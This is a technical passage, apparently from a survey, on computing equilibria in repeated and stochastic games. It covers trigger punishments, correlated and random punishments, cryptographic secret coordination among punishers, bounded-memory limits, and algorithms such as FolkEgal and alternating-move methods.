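Finally, the theorem requires strategies that withstand every deviation, including those that no fast program could find. The kibitzer in the proof needs to know the other players' mixed actions in each round, but doesn't need unusual computing power. Halpern and colleagues accept the proof, but show that an ε-equilibrium is easy to find if the players have limited computing power and can keep secrets from one another, assuming secure public-key encryption exists.

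## Coordinated, random and milder punishments, 1971 to 2013

The easiest way for three or more players to sustain cooperation is to punish a deviator by returning to a stage-game equilibrium they already know. Friedman proposed this in 1971 for oligopolies, markets in which the same few firms compete period after period. The paper, reprinted as *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames* (1989), argues that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in such games and replaces it with "temptation".

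### Going back to a known equilibrium

Suppose three players can each put 1 unit of money into a common fund or keep it. The fund doubles what it receives and splits the total equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. A player's profit depends on how many of the others contribute.

| Others who contribute | Profit from contributing | Profit from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
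| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

A player always gets 1/3 more by withholding, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is that nobody contributes and everybody gets 0. In the repeated game, the players can all contribute until somebody withholds, and then never contribute again. A deviator gets 4/3 once and 0 afterwards, which is worth (1 − γ) · 4/3. This is at most 1, the payoff from contributing, if γ is at least 1/4. With average payoffs, these strategies always sustain cooperation.

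Nobody has to compute a minmax value, and extra players cause no difficulty. If k players take part and the fund multiplies contributions by b, where b lies between 1 and k, cooperation requires

γ ≥ (k − b) / (b(k − 1)).

With b = 2, this is 1/4 for three players and about 0.49 for 100 players, and it never reaches 1/2.

The same method works in any stage game with a known equilibrium and an outcome that every player prefers to it. If player i gets vᵢ from the preferred outcome, eᵢ from the equilibrium and at most dᵢ from a one-round deviation, γ must be at least (dᵢ − vᵢ)/(dᵢ − eᵢ) for every player. The threat is credible because nobody can gain by leaving a stage-game equilibrium while the others repeat it. The strategies are therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Friedman claimed only a Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games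 with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

In the public goods game, withholding is also the harshest punishment, since a player who withholds can't get less than 0. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, notes that if some stage-game equilibrium holds everyone to their minmax value, returning to it as punishment can sustain every feasible list of payoffs above the threat point.

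In other games, the known equilibrium gives players too high a payoff to deter them from deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of a market with two firms in which one takes the larger share, as it would if it could commit to its output first. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output, but never below 0. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If firm A produces 6 and firm B produces 3, the price is 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. The folk theorem allows this division because A could hold B's profit to 0 by flooding the market. But a return to the one-shot equilibrium would raise B's profit from 9 to 16, so B would deviate to bring it about.

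The method also fails if nobody knows a stage-game equilibrium, and with three or more players even an approximate one can be hard to find. A rough approximation is enough when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating from the punishment, a deviator gets at most eᵢ + ε per round. This deters deviation if vᵢ is higher than eᵢ + ε and the players are patient. But a threat based on an approximate equilibrium may not be credible, because the punishers might also gain by deviating from it.

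### A secret signal for the punishers

Secret coordination turns the punishers' problem into a linear program. Kontogiannis (2015), in *Learning, Enforcement and Equilibria*, explains how to build an equilibrium on this, a result published with Paul Spirakis in 2008. Players 1 and 2 act as a single player who plays the pair (a, b) with probability w_ab. Their task is to

minimize z, subject to

- the sum over all a and b of u₃(a, b, c) · w_ab ≤ z, for every action c of player 3,
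- the w's add up to 1, with none below zero.

In the earlier guessing game, the solution is the shared secret coin. With ten actions per player, the program has 101 unknowns and ten ceilings. With k players and n actions each, there are n^(k−1) joint actions, still fewer than the entries in the payoff table.

To carry out the punishment, players 1 and 2 need a new signal in every round, hidden from player 3 until player 3 has moved. Fudenberg and Maskin mention in a footnote that hidden signals can make punishments harsher when there are three or more players, but they exclude such signals, as did most of the literature on repeated games.

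The signal can be short. Hansen and colleagues use a theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow to limit how many actions a punisher needs, and the same limit applies to pairs of actions. If each of three players has 100 actions, players 1 and 2 have 10,000 pairs to choose from, but some optimal punishment uses at most 100 of them, though perhaps with unequal probabilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a suitable list of 256 equally likely pairs, possibly with repeats, is enough. Players 1 and 2 can then pick a pair with eight secret coin tosses per round. With 10,000 actions per player, they would need nine.

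The rest of the construction resembles Littman and Stone's. A computer looks for a point that gives every player more than their correlated minmax value. With k players, mixing at most k outcomes is enough to reach that point. The players rotate through these outcomes, each acting alone. If somebody deviates, the others hand control to what Kontogiannis calls a "punishment correlation device", which draws their joint actions for a set number of rounds before the rotation resumes. If several players deviate at once, the device punishes the one with the lowest number.

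The result is an equilibrium under average payoffs, but not a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense, since the strategies depend on the device. Kontogiannis calls it "almost" a Nash equilibrium because the players need the device only for punishments, which never happen if everyone follows the schedule.

If no point gives every player more than their correlated minmax value, the computer finds the largest number of players who can exceed theirs at the same time. If that number is two, those two play a repeated game between themselves while the others play defensively. This settles every three-player game. With four or more players, it can happen that at least three players, but not all, can exceed their values together. Kontogiannis lists this case as open.

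Even the kibitzer's games become easy in this setting. Players 1 and 2 can again repeat any pair of actions while the kibitzer copies player 1, so everyone gets 0. The threats are as follows.

- If player 1 or 2 deviates, the other keeps playing the same action, and the kibitzer names the deviator's best response to it in the original game. The deviator gets at most 0 per round.
- If the kibitzer deviates, players 1 and 2 switch to the joint probabilities from the linear program. The kibitzer then also gets at most 0 per round.

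The second threat works because an equilibrium of the original game would hold the kibitzer to 0, and the program searches over all joint probabilities, including every such equilibrium. Its solution is therefore at least as harsh, and nobody has to find an equilibrium of the original game. This arrangement can fail with discounting, because the kibitzer may gain from exploiting a mistake in the first round and lose nothing later.

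The main practical difficulty is providing the device. A trusted third party could run it, or the punishers could share a long list of random numbers in advance. Kontogiannis left open how players could do without a central device, but the punishers can use encryption if the punished player has limited computing power.

### Punishments drawn at random

Andersen and Conitzer need neither a known equilibrium nor a secret signal, because a randomly chosen punishment is often harsh enough. Their algorithm works as follows for a chosen number r:

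1. For each player j, every other player draws r of their own actions at random. Their plan for punishing j is to randomize evenly over these r actions.
2. Compute wⱼ, the highest payoff that j can get against this punishment.
3. Go through the outcomes of the stage game, starting with those that played no part in step 2, until one gives every player j at least wⱼ.
4. Output this outcome and the punishments, or report failure if there is no such outcome.

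The players repeat the outcome and punish any deviator forever. These strategies form an exact Nash equilibrium under average payoffs, as in the folk theorem's proof. If the outcome gives each player j strictly more than wⱼ, they also form an equilibrium under discounting when γ is close enough to 1.

To see why this can work, suppose every payoff in the table is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With k players, the expected payoff from each of the punished player's actions is the average of r^(k−1) of these numbers. For large r, all these averages, including the highest, are close to 1/2. The algorithm then needs an outcome that gives every player slightly more than 1/2, and in a three-player game almost one outcome in eight does.

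Andersen and Conitzer turned this into a bound. The probability that every punishment holds its target to w or less is at least

1 − kn · exp(−2r^(k−1)(w − 1/2)²).

If it does, each fresh outcome gives everyone at least w with probability (1 − w)^k or more, so the chance of failing x times in a row is at most (1 − (1 − w)^k)^x. Combining the two, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2ε if

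√(ln(kn/ε) / (2r^(k−1))) + (1 − ε^(1/x))^(1/k) ≤ 1/2,

as long as there are x fresh outcomes to examine. It reads at most knr^(k−1) + kx payoffs.

For three players with 100 actions each, the payoff table has 3 million entries. For a 99% chance of success, the bound on the number of payoffs the algorithm reads is lowest with r = 7 and x = 1,179, at 18,237 payoffs, or 0.6% of the table. This bound is conservative because it allows for punishments that leave a player with 0.835, whereas the best of 100 averages of 49 random numbers is typically about 0.6. At that level, about one outcome in 16 is good enough. In a two-player game with 100 actions each, the table has only 20,000 entries, and the algorithm reads up to 7,610 of them for the same guarantee. The share of the table it reads falls towards zero as games grow. Reading a small share is most useful when each payoff takes a lot of work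 to calculate, for example because it requires a simulation.

### Where random punishments win and lose

For their experiments, Andersen and Conitzer used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games of many standard types. Because some types of game need quite specific punishments, they changed the algorithm to draw new punishments periodically and keep the best one found for each player. They also treated the algorithm as if a linear-programming method were running in parallel, and counted the time of both. The combination therefore always found a solution and never took more than twice as long as linear programming alone. Each data point is the average of 1,000 games.

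With two players, the combination was faster than linear programming alone on eight types of game and slower on ten.

| Faster with random punishments | Slower with random punishments |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random games | Random zero-sum games |
| Games with correlated random payoffs | Price competition between firms |
| Two kinds of game built from interactions in a network | Quantity competition between two firms |
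| Dispersion games, where players want to choose different actions | Three kinds of local-effect game, where nearby actions affect each other |
| Minimum-effort games | Guessing two-thirds of the average |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Choosing a location |
| War of attrition | Majority voting |
| | Grab the Dollar |

The results were similar with three players, though fewer types of game were available. Linear programming had an advantage here because it could use coordinated punishments, but only about 40% of the equilibria it found worked without coordination, compared with more than 80% for the combined method. The remaining games still required a secret signal, so the experiments did not find a Nash equilibrium in every three-player game.

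Random punishments fail in zero-sum games because players can agree on an outcome only if both punishments are the harshest possible. Suppose player 1's minmax value is v, so player 2's is −v. A random punishment leaves player 1 with w₁ ≥ v and player 2 with w₂ ≥ −v, and each player must get at least that much from the agreed outcome. The payoffs in every outcome add up to 0, so this is possible only if w₁ = v, w₂ = −v and the outcome pays exactly those amounts. In rock-paper-scissors, a punisher who randomizes evenly between rock and paper lets the other player earn 1/2 by always playing paper. If both players are punished this way, each needs at least 1/2 from the agreed outcome, and no outcome gives both that much.

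The same argument covers games that are close to zero-sum, with any number of players. The total amount by which the punishments fall short of the harshest ones can't be larger than the players' combined gain from the agreed outcome over the threat point. In the kibitzer's games this combined gain is always 0, so the two original players would have to happen to play an exact equilibrium of their one-shot game when they randomize evenly over a random set of actions.

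### Hard games and likely games

Under standard assumptions, the worst-case hardness results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an equilibrium in every repeated three-player game, but not one that usually succeeds. Andersen and Conitzer proved that their algorithm usually succeeds on large, uniformly random games, which are very different from the hard games of Borgs and colleagues.

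But uniformly random games are a poor model of ordinary conflicts. In a random three-player game with 100 actions each, about 1,000 of the million outcomes give all three players more than 0.9 out of 1. Players who divide a market or a budget rarely have so many ways to satisfy everyone. The random method lost on the GAMUT games between competing firms, which are probably a better guide to such situations.

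Researchers who test AI agents have mostly chosen games whose equilibria are easy to compute. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four social dilemmas, games in which players are tempted to act against their common interest. In each, repeatedly crossing out actions that are never better than some alternative leads to a bad equilibrium. The paper also restates Friedman's result that repetition can sustain any outcome everyone prefers to a stage-game equilibrium, with the discount factor γ as the probability of another round. The γ that full cooperation requires can be calculated from the paper's payoff tables.

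| Game | Payoff from cooperation | Best payoff from deviating | Payoff in the bad equilibrium | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (second player) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns, so only the second player is tempted to deviate. The difficulty of computing an equilibrium can't explain why agents fail to cooperate in these games. But success in them is weak evidence about how agents would do in games with no obvious bad equilibrium to revert to after a deviation.

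Andersen and Conitzer expect that players in most real interactions can sustain cooperation without finding the harshest punishments. They note that people manage to cooperate although nobody could write down all the payoffs of real life, let alone compute those punishments. Their experiments don't test this, because GAMUT's games come from textbooks and research papers. But a player with a payoff table doesn't need to know in advance whether the game is typical. When the random method returns an outcome and a set of punishments, anyone can check whether each player gets at least as much from the outcome as from the best response to being punished. If so, the outcome and punishments form an exact equilibrium under average payoffs, however hard other games of the same size may be.

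## Secret coordination by players with limited computing power, 1998 to 2019

A shared secret signal makes the harshest punishment easy to compute, but the punishers need a way to get one. Halpern and colleagues showed in 2013 that the punishers can create it through their ordinary moves, even though the player being punished sees those moves, as long as that player cannot break encryption. They accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues that equilibria of repeated three-player games are hard to find, but dispute its implications. They argue that the difficulty of finding an equilibrium matters partly because real players have limited computing power, so a player looking for a profitable deviation should face the same limit.

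### Two changes to the model

In both papers, each player's strategy is a program that takes a polynomial number of steps per round. Borgs and colleagues test an equilibrium against every possible deviation, but Halpern and colleagues test it only against those that a polynomial-time program can carry out. Halpern and colleagues also give each program a private memory, which can store a secret key or the results of earlier coin tosses, while the programs in Borgs and colleagues' paper have access only to the public history.

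Neither change would help on its own. If programs have no private memory, the kibitzer can learn the other players' mixed actions in polynomial time by running copies of their programs on the public history. If programs have private memory but deviators have unlimited computing power, a deviator can work out from the history what the memories must contain.

The new definition has to cover a whole sequence of games, because "polynomial time" means nothing for a single game of fixed size. Take games G₁, G₂, …, where n measures the size of Gₙ, and let Mₙ be the list of the players' programs for Gₙ. These lists form a computational ε-equilibrium if, for every player i and every polynomial-time program D, there is a size n₀ such that for all n ≥ n₀

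payoff to i from (D, Mₙ without i's program) ≤ payoff to i from Mₙ + ε(n).

The program D may contain extra information for each game size, such as a description of the other players' programs. It must be chosen before those players toss their coins, so it cannot contain the keys they will draw.

### Sharing a secret in public

Without encryption, punishers cannot build up a shared secret through moves that everyone sees. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, explain that the punishers' moves may depend on each other through past play, but to a player who knows the whole history, their next moves are independent. Encryption lets the punishers put a secret into the history without the punished player being able to read it.

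The algorithm first needs a schedule that gives every player at least their correlated minmax value. Halpern and colleagues use a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which a linear program can find. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. Each player gets at least their correlated minmax value, because they could always ignore the mediator and play the best fixed action against the others. In the repeated game, the players don't need a mediator because they can follow a fixed cycle of the same outcomes in roughly the same proportions.

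Their strategy has three phases.

1. **Cooperation.** The players follow the cycle until somebody deviates.
2. **Key exchange.** Each punisher creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. The punishers announce their public keys through their moves. One of them then chooses a random string of bits, the seed, and sends it to each of the others, encrypted with that player's public key.
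3. **Punishment.** In every round, each punisher feeds the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function. Its outputs look like coin tosses to any polynomial-time program that doesn't have the seed. All the punishers get the same output and use it to choose their parts of a joint action, with the probabilities from the linear program for coordinated punishment.

To send bits, a player treats some actions as 0 and the rest as 1. In the earlier guessing game, where player 3 tries to guess the matching choices of players 1 and 2, heads could stand for 0 and tails for 1. Player 2 sends a public key, and player 1 replies with an encrypted seed. From then on, both play heads when the function's output starts with 0 and tails when it starts with 1. Player 3 sees every move but can guess right only about half the time, and so gets about 1/2 per round, whereas players 1 and 2 could not push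 this payoff below 3/4 by randomizing independently.

A player with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed and keep the one that matches the punishers' past moves. A 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

### Why watching the exchange does not help

The proof starts with an ideal punishment and replaces its parts one at a time. In the ideal version, the punishers share truly random coins that player 3 cannot see, and the encrypted messages contain only zeros. Player 3 then can't get more than the correlated minmax value, apart from a tiny rounding error when coin tosses can only approximate a probability, such as one third.

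The next step replaces the random coins with the pseudorandom function but leaves the zeros in the messages. If some fast program for player 3 then earned noticeably more than before, anyone could use it to tell pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, by simulating the game many times with the functions in question and checking whether player 3's average payoff rose. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the increase is μ, n/μ² simulations make the probability of a wrong answer shrink exponentially in n. For n = 128 and an increase of 0.01, this takes 1.28 million simulations. But by definition, no fast program can tell the two kinds of function apart, so no such program for player 3 exists.

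The last step replaces the zeros in the messages with the real seed. If this let player 3 earn noticeably more, the same kind of simulation could distinguish an encrypted seed from encrypted zeros, which secure encryption also rules out. Player 3's advantage in the real punishment is therefore negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of n.

A program's time limit grows with the number of rounds played, so a deviator could eventually try every key. With discounting, breaking the key that late gains the deviator almost nothing, because all rounds after the first n/(1 − γ) together carry a weight of at most e⁻ⁿ. With average payoffs, a deviator who broke the key after any finite time would still get the full benefit, so a single key would not be enough.

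### Where the kibitzer's argument fails

The kibitzer theorem depends on the kibitzer always being able to break even by copying player 1, which works only if player 2's action is independent of player 1's. Suppose the original game gives both players a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If players 1 and 2 both follow a coin toss hidden from the kibitzer, they always match. The kibitzer would have to know how the coin landed to break even, because without that information it suggests the wrong action half the time and loses 1/2 per round on average.

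The proof for approximate equilibria also fails, because it relies on a kibitzer who can exploit the largest mistake in every round. In the linear program's solution to the kibitzer's version of matching pennies, players 1 and 2 play all four pairs of choices equally often. One of them could always have gained 2 by choosing differently, so a kibitzer who knew the seed, and therefore the exact pair in each round, would earn 2 every time. Without the seed, the kibitzer earns nothing on average.

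Even if the extraction algorithm of Borgs and colleagues could read the players' memories, it would find a mistake worth 2 in every round of this punishment, so it would not find a one-shot equilibrium. The real kibitzer cannot exploit these mistakes, so the repeated-game equilibrium does not require them to be small. To punish the kibitzer, players 1 and 2 only need the joint probabilities from the linear program. Under these probabilities, neither player would gain, on average, by switching to a single fixed action.

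The results of both papers therefore hold for the same games. In both, ε and 1 − γ can each shrink as any fixed inverse power of n, although Halpern and colleagues need 1 − γ to be small enough for the game and the chosen ε.

### Credible threats

Halpern and colleagues also constructed a version with credible threats, in which the punishment ends after a set number of rounds and the players return to the point in the cycle where a player deviated. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) lists this version as a separate 2014 conference paper, and Halpern and colleagues included it in their 2019 journal article.

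The usual definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to be an equilibrium after every possible history. When players have private memory, the strategies must also be an approximate equilibrium whatever those memories contain. For example, a punisher may have lost the seed, and the strategy then prescribes a fixed action until the punishment ends.

A harder problem is that once a public key has appeared, some program exists with the matching secret key built in, even if nobody has a practical way to find it. This is harmless in the Nash version, because a deviator has to choose a program before the players draw their keys. In the credible version, the strategies must also withstand a deviator who switches to such a program afterwards. The punishers therefore draw new keys and a new seed for every punishment, so a known key helps the deviator during only one punishment.

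The punishment has to be much longer than the key exchange, during which the deviator may still do well. Suppose the players have ten actions each, payoffs lie between −1 and 1 with minmax values of 0, ε is 0.1 and the exchange takes 1,000 rounds. The punishment in the proof then lasts about 100,000 rounds, and 1 − γ must be at most about 1 in 6 million. With players this patient, the exchange and punishment together change anyone's discounted payoff by less than ε/3, so the punishers have no strong reason to avoid punishing. The definition would also tolerate a single unpunished deviation, so the purpose of the threat is to stop players from deviating repeatedly.

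A deviator limited to polynomial-time programs has no best response, because for every such program, a slightly slower one does better. Halpern and colleagues therefore can't use the normal method of proving that repeated deviation doesn't raise a player's payoff, which is to compute the best response. Instead, they show how to turn any deviating program into one that deviates every time the cycle resumes, without lowering its payoff or making it much slower. They then only have to bound the payoff of these persistent deviators.

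### Many players with few neighbours

Both versions also work for some games with many players, such as graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. A full payoff table for 100 players with two actions each would have more than 10³² entries, but a graphical game in which each of those players has three neighbours needs only 1,600.

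Only a player's neighbours can affect that player's payoff, so only they need to coordinate a punishment. If the number of neighbours stays below a fixed limit, the linear program for the punishment stays small however many players there are. Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown had already shown in 2011 how to find, in polynomial time, a correlated equilibrium that mixes few enough outcomes to write down.

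### Earlier uses of encryption in games

Game theorists had used encryption to coordinate players before. In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, Gossner (1998) studied polynomial-time players who can talk publicly during a repeated game. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, Gossner proved a folk theorem in which the correlated minmax value replaces the ordinary one, and this allows more equilibria.

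Gossner (2000), in *Sharing a long secret in a few public words*, removed the need for a separate conversation. Halpern and colleagues describe the strategy as similar to theirs. Gossner's results are for three players and, as Gossner stated, do not hold when payoffs are discounted. Gossner did not discuss how hard the strategies are to find. Halpern and colleagues can include discounting because they allow an error of ε, which covers what a player gains by deviating during the key exchange.

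Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, gave a protocol for two-player games in which the players can talk to each other directly. It was intended to achieve any correlated equilibrium without a mediator, by making profitable deviations too hard to compute. Teague (2008) criticized their result in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*.

### Patience, large games and secure encryption

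The general proof works only for very patient players. For three players with ten actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, the cycle may need up to 61,000 rounds to match a correlated equilibrium that mixes all 1,000 outcomes. The bound requires 1 − γ to be at most about 1 in 3.7 million. Many games need much less patience. In a kibitzer game, the players can repeat a single outcome that gives everyone 0, so only the key exchange matters. If the exchange takes 1,000 rounds and nobody can gain more than 1 per round, a 1 − γ of 1 in 10,000 is enough. If γ is the probability of another round, the game then lasts 10,000 rounds on average.

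The error ε is essential in some of these games. In the kibitzer's version of matching pennies, a kibitzer keeps whatever it gains before the punishment starts. The strategies are an approximate equilibrium only because these gains are small compared with the whole game.

The theorem does not guarantee anything about any particular game. The seed has n bits, where n is the number of actions, so players with ten actions would use one of only 1,024 seeds, and a deviator could quickly try them all. Players in a small game could choose a longer seed, but they would have to spend more rounds exchanging keys and be more patient.

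The proof also assumes that every player observes every action exactly, so it includes no error correction. A single misread action could make a player start a punishment by mistake, or garble a key so that the punishers end up with different seeds and stop coordinating without knowing it.

The only remaining cryptographic assumption is that some secure public-key encryption scheme exists, because such a scheme can also be used to build pseudorandom functions. Nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. But encryption can be based on the same noisy systems of linear equations that cryptographers have used to argue that PPAD is hard. If these systems are as hard to solve as they appear, equilibria of repeated three-player games are hard to find when every deviation counts but easy to find when only fast programs can deviate. OpenAI and Anthropic announced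 weaknesses in deployed cryptography in December 2026, but these do not by themselves refute the assumption. One secure scheme is enough, and the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

### Secrets hidden by a short memory

Punishers can also coordinate secretly without encryption if the player they are punishing has limited memory. In Bavly and Peretz's model, each player draws a strategy at random before the game starts, and the strategy can respond only to a fixed number of recent rounds. Their example is the guessing game with every payoff lowered by 1.

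Suppose players 1 and 2 remember k rounds each. Ron Peretz showed in 2013 that they can play, to a close approximation, a repeating sequence of 2k joint moves that look like tosses of a shared coin. If player 3 remembers fewer than 2k rounds, they can't predict the next joint move from what they remember of the other players' moves. Player 3 may still be able to predict it by recording information in their own moves, which are also part of the history they remember. But players 1 and 2 see those moves too and might use them to coordinate better.

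In *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality*, Neyman and Bavly (2014) showed that players who can use more complex strategies can coordinate the moves of weaker players while hiding the coordination from an opponent of intermediate strength.

Bavly and Peretz proved a limit on such secrets. If player 3 remembers m rounds, the other two remember at most k each, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then coordination can push player 3 below the ordinary minmax value by at most

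2 · √(ln |A| · k/m),

plus an error that vanishes as the memories grow. Here |A| is the number of outcomes of the stage game, which is 8 in the guessing game. To be sure of getting at least about 0.70 there, instead of the ordinary minmax value of 0.75, player 3 needs to remember about 3,300 times as many rounds as the punishers. The bound is only a guarantee, so a shorter memory might also be enough in this game. But no fixed multiple of the punishers' memory is enough in every game. For any multiple, Peretz constructed games in which the punishers can still hold player 3 close to the correlated minmax value.

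## States, turns, credibility and memory, 1985 to 2023

Littman and Stone's algorithm for two players assumes that the payoff table never changes, that both players move at once, that only long-run averages matter and that the game never ends. Changing one of these assumptions can make two-player games hard to solve. Letting players take turns makes exact equilibria harder to find for two players but approximate ones easier to find for three or more.

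### Games that move between states

In a stochastic game, each state has its own payoff table, and the players' actions determine both their payoffs and the next state. Munoz de Cote and Littman studied a repeated version in 2008. Every round starts in the same state and ends with a fixed probability after each step. The players maximize their average payoff per round.

Writing such a game as one large payoff table is hopeless. A plan for a round assigns an action to every state, so a player with five actions and 50 states has about 10³⁵ unmixed plans, even without plans that depend on earlier steps. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, FolkEgal, works without the table:

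1. Solve two zero-sum stochastic games, one for each player, to within ε/2. Each solution consists of a player's minmax value, that player's defensive strategy and the opponent's punishing strategy.
2. Treat players A and B as one decision maker who controls every move. Find the joint plan that is best for A, and then the one that is best for B.
3. If the plan that is best for A still gives B the larger gain over the minmax value, keep that plan, and do the same with the roles reversed. Otherwise, search between the two plans for the egalitarian point, where both players gain equally.
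4. If both players gain more than ε, return a schedule that reaches this point, with the punishing strategies as threats. If not, return the defensive strategies.

Step 2 is a single-player planning problem, called a Markov decision process, that computers can solve in polynomial time. The search in step 3 solves a series of these problems. L starts as the payoffs from the plan that is best for B, and R as the payoffs from the plan that is best for A. The algorithm picks weights for the two players that give L and R the same weighted total, then finds the plan with the highest weighted total. If that plan is no better than L and R, no feasible point lies beyond the line between them, and the search ends. Otherwise its payoffs replace L if they favour B, or R if they favour A. At the end, the players alternate between the plans for L and R in the proportion that equalizes their gains.

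At every stage, the egalitarian point lies in a triangle that has the line from L to R as its base, because earlier steps have ruled out everything beyond the other two sides. Each step at least halves the triangle's area. In a triangle of area ν, no point is further than √(2ν) from the longest side, so stopping there costs each player at most that much. If the first triangle has area ν₀, the error is at most ε after T steps, where

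T ≥ log₂(2ν₀/ε²).

For an area of 10,000 and an error of 0.01, this is 28 steps. Making the error ten times smaller adds only seven more.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on the grid game described earlier and on four others. They compared it with a method that computes a correlated equilibrium in every state, and with purely defensive play. The table lists A's payoff and then B's for the four other games.

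| Game | Defensive play | Correlated equilibrium in each state | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |

In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can rush to a shared goal in the centre or walk further to a private one. Rushing gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. FolkEgal found an arrangement in which one player walks to the centre but waits beside the goal until the other is ready to score too, and the players swap roles every round. This is slightly better than the arrangement Munoz de Cote and Littman expected, in which both players go to their private goals and rushing to the centre serves only as a threat.

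The correlated method reached a Nash equilibrium in all five games tested, but nothing guarantees this, and the method never converges in some other games. FolkEgal is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but its answer is approximate because an exact equilibrium of a stochastic game can require unlimited precision. Two-player games with states therefore remain easy to solve approximately when threats can sustain a gain for both players.

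### Strategies that see only the current state

Much of the work on stochastic games concerns stationary strategies, which choose a mixed action from the current state alone. They are short to describe, but a player using one cannot punish a past deviation unless it changed the state. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so a stationary player treats cooperators and defectors alike, and the only stationary equilibrium is permanent defection. More generally, a stationary Nash equilibrium of a game with one state is a one-shot equilibrium played in every round, and finding one is PPAD-hard even for two players.

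Stationary equilibria are hard to find in stochastic games even under a weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium. Under this concept, a mediator draws a joint action at random, and each player decides whether to obey before learning their own part. In a one-shot game, a linear program finds such an equilibrium quickly. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding the stationary version in discounted stochastic games is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error.

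In the hard games, only one player acts in each state, so the mediator has no simultaneous actions to correlate and every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium. The hardness result is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every state. If it only has to hold on average over the possible starting states, the proof relies on the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

The problem is also hard in games where correlation does matter. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study two-player games in which one player alone determines the next state but both affect the payoffs. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. Finding an equilibrium becomes easy if the players may share a random seed at the start and use it to choose among stationary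 plans. The seed links their choices in different states, so their joint behaviour no longer depends on the current state alone.

Strategies that also depend on the number of steps played avoid the problem in all stochastic games with discounting. Steps after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) have almost no effect on the total discounted payoff, so an algorithm can solve a linear program for the last step that matters, use the resulting payoffs to solve the step before, and continue back to the start. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 46 steps. The method finds only coarse correlated equilibria, since finding a Nash equilibrium this way would require solving a PPAD-hard problem at each step.

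### Taking turns

In the alternating-move games of Roth and colleagues, one player at a time changes their action while everyone else's latest action stays in effect. All players receive a payoff after every move and care about their long-run average. This roughly describes two gas stations that face each other and can change their prices at any time.

Turn-taking solves the punishers' coordination problem. In the guessing game with simultaneous moves, players 1 and 2 had to match each other while keeping their choice secret from player 3. When players take turns, everyone sees the latest actions before moving, so the punishers gain nothing from secrecy or randomness, and a computer can plan for all of them as if they were one player. In rock-paper-scissors with alternating moves, for example, it is an equilibrium for both players always to choose the action that beats the other's latest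 one. Each wins half the time, and neither needs to randomize.

Punishing a player becomes a mean-payoff game, in which two opponents move a token along the arrows of a network. Every arrow carries a number, and whoever owns the token's current position chooses the next arrow. One opponent wants the long-run average of the numbers to be high, and the other wants it to be low. In the punishment game, a position records everyone's latest action and whose turn it is. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that both opponents have optimal strategies that always choose the same arrow from a given position.

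The best algorithm available to Roth and colleagues took time that grew with the size of the numbers on the arrows, not just with how many digits they had. They therefore rounded the payoffs to multiples of a small number, which keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the payoff table and 1/ε. In the resulting ε-equilibrium, each player follows a defensive strategy, and the others punish anyone who stops doing so. The method works for any number of players.

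Rounding does not help with exact equilibria. Velner proved that exact equilibria of two-player zero-sum games with alternating moves can be computed in polynomial time if and only if mean-payoff games in general can be solved in polynomial time. When the players move simultaneously, linear programming solves the same games exactly. Finding the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff is also as hard as solving mean-payoff games, for any number of players.

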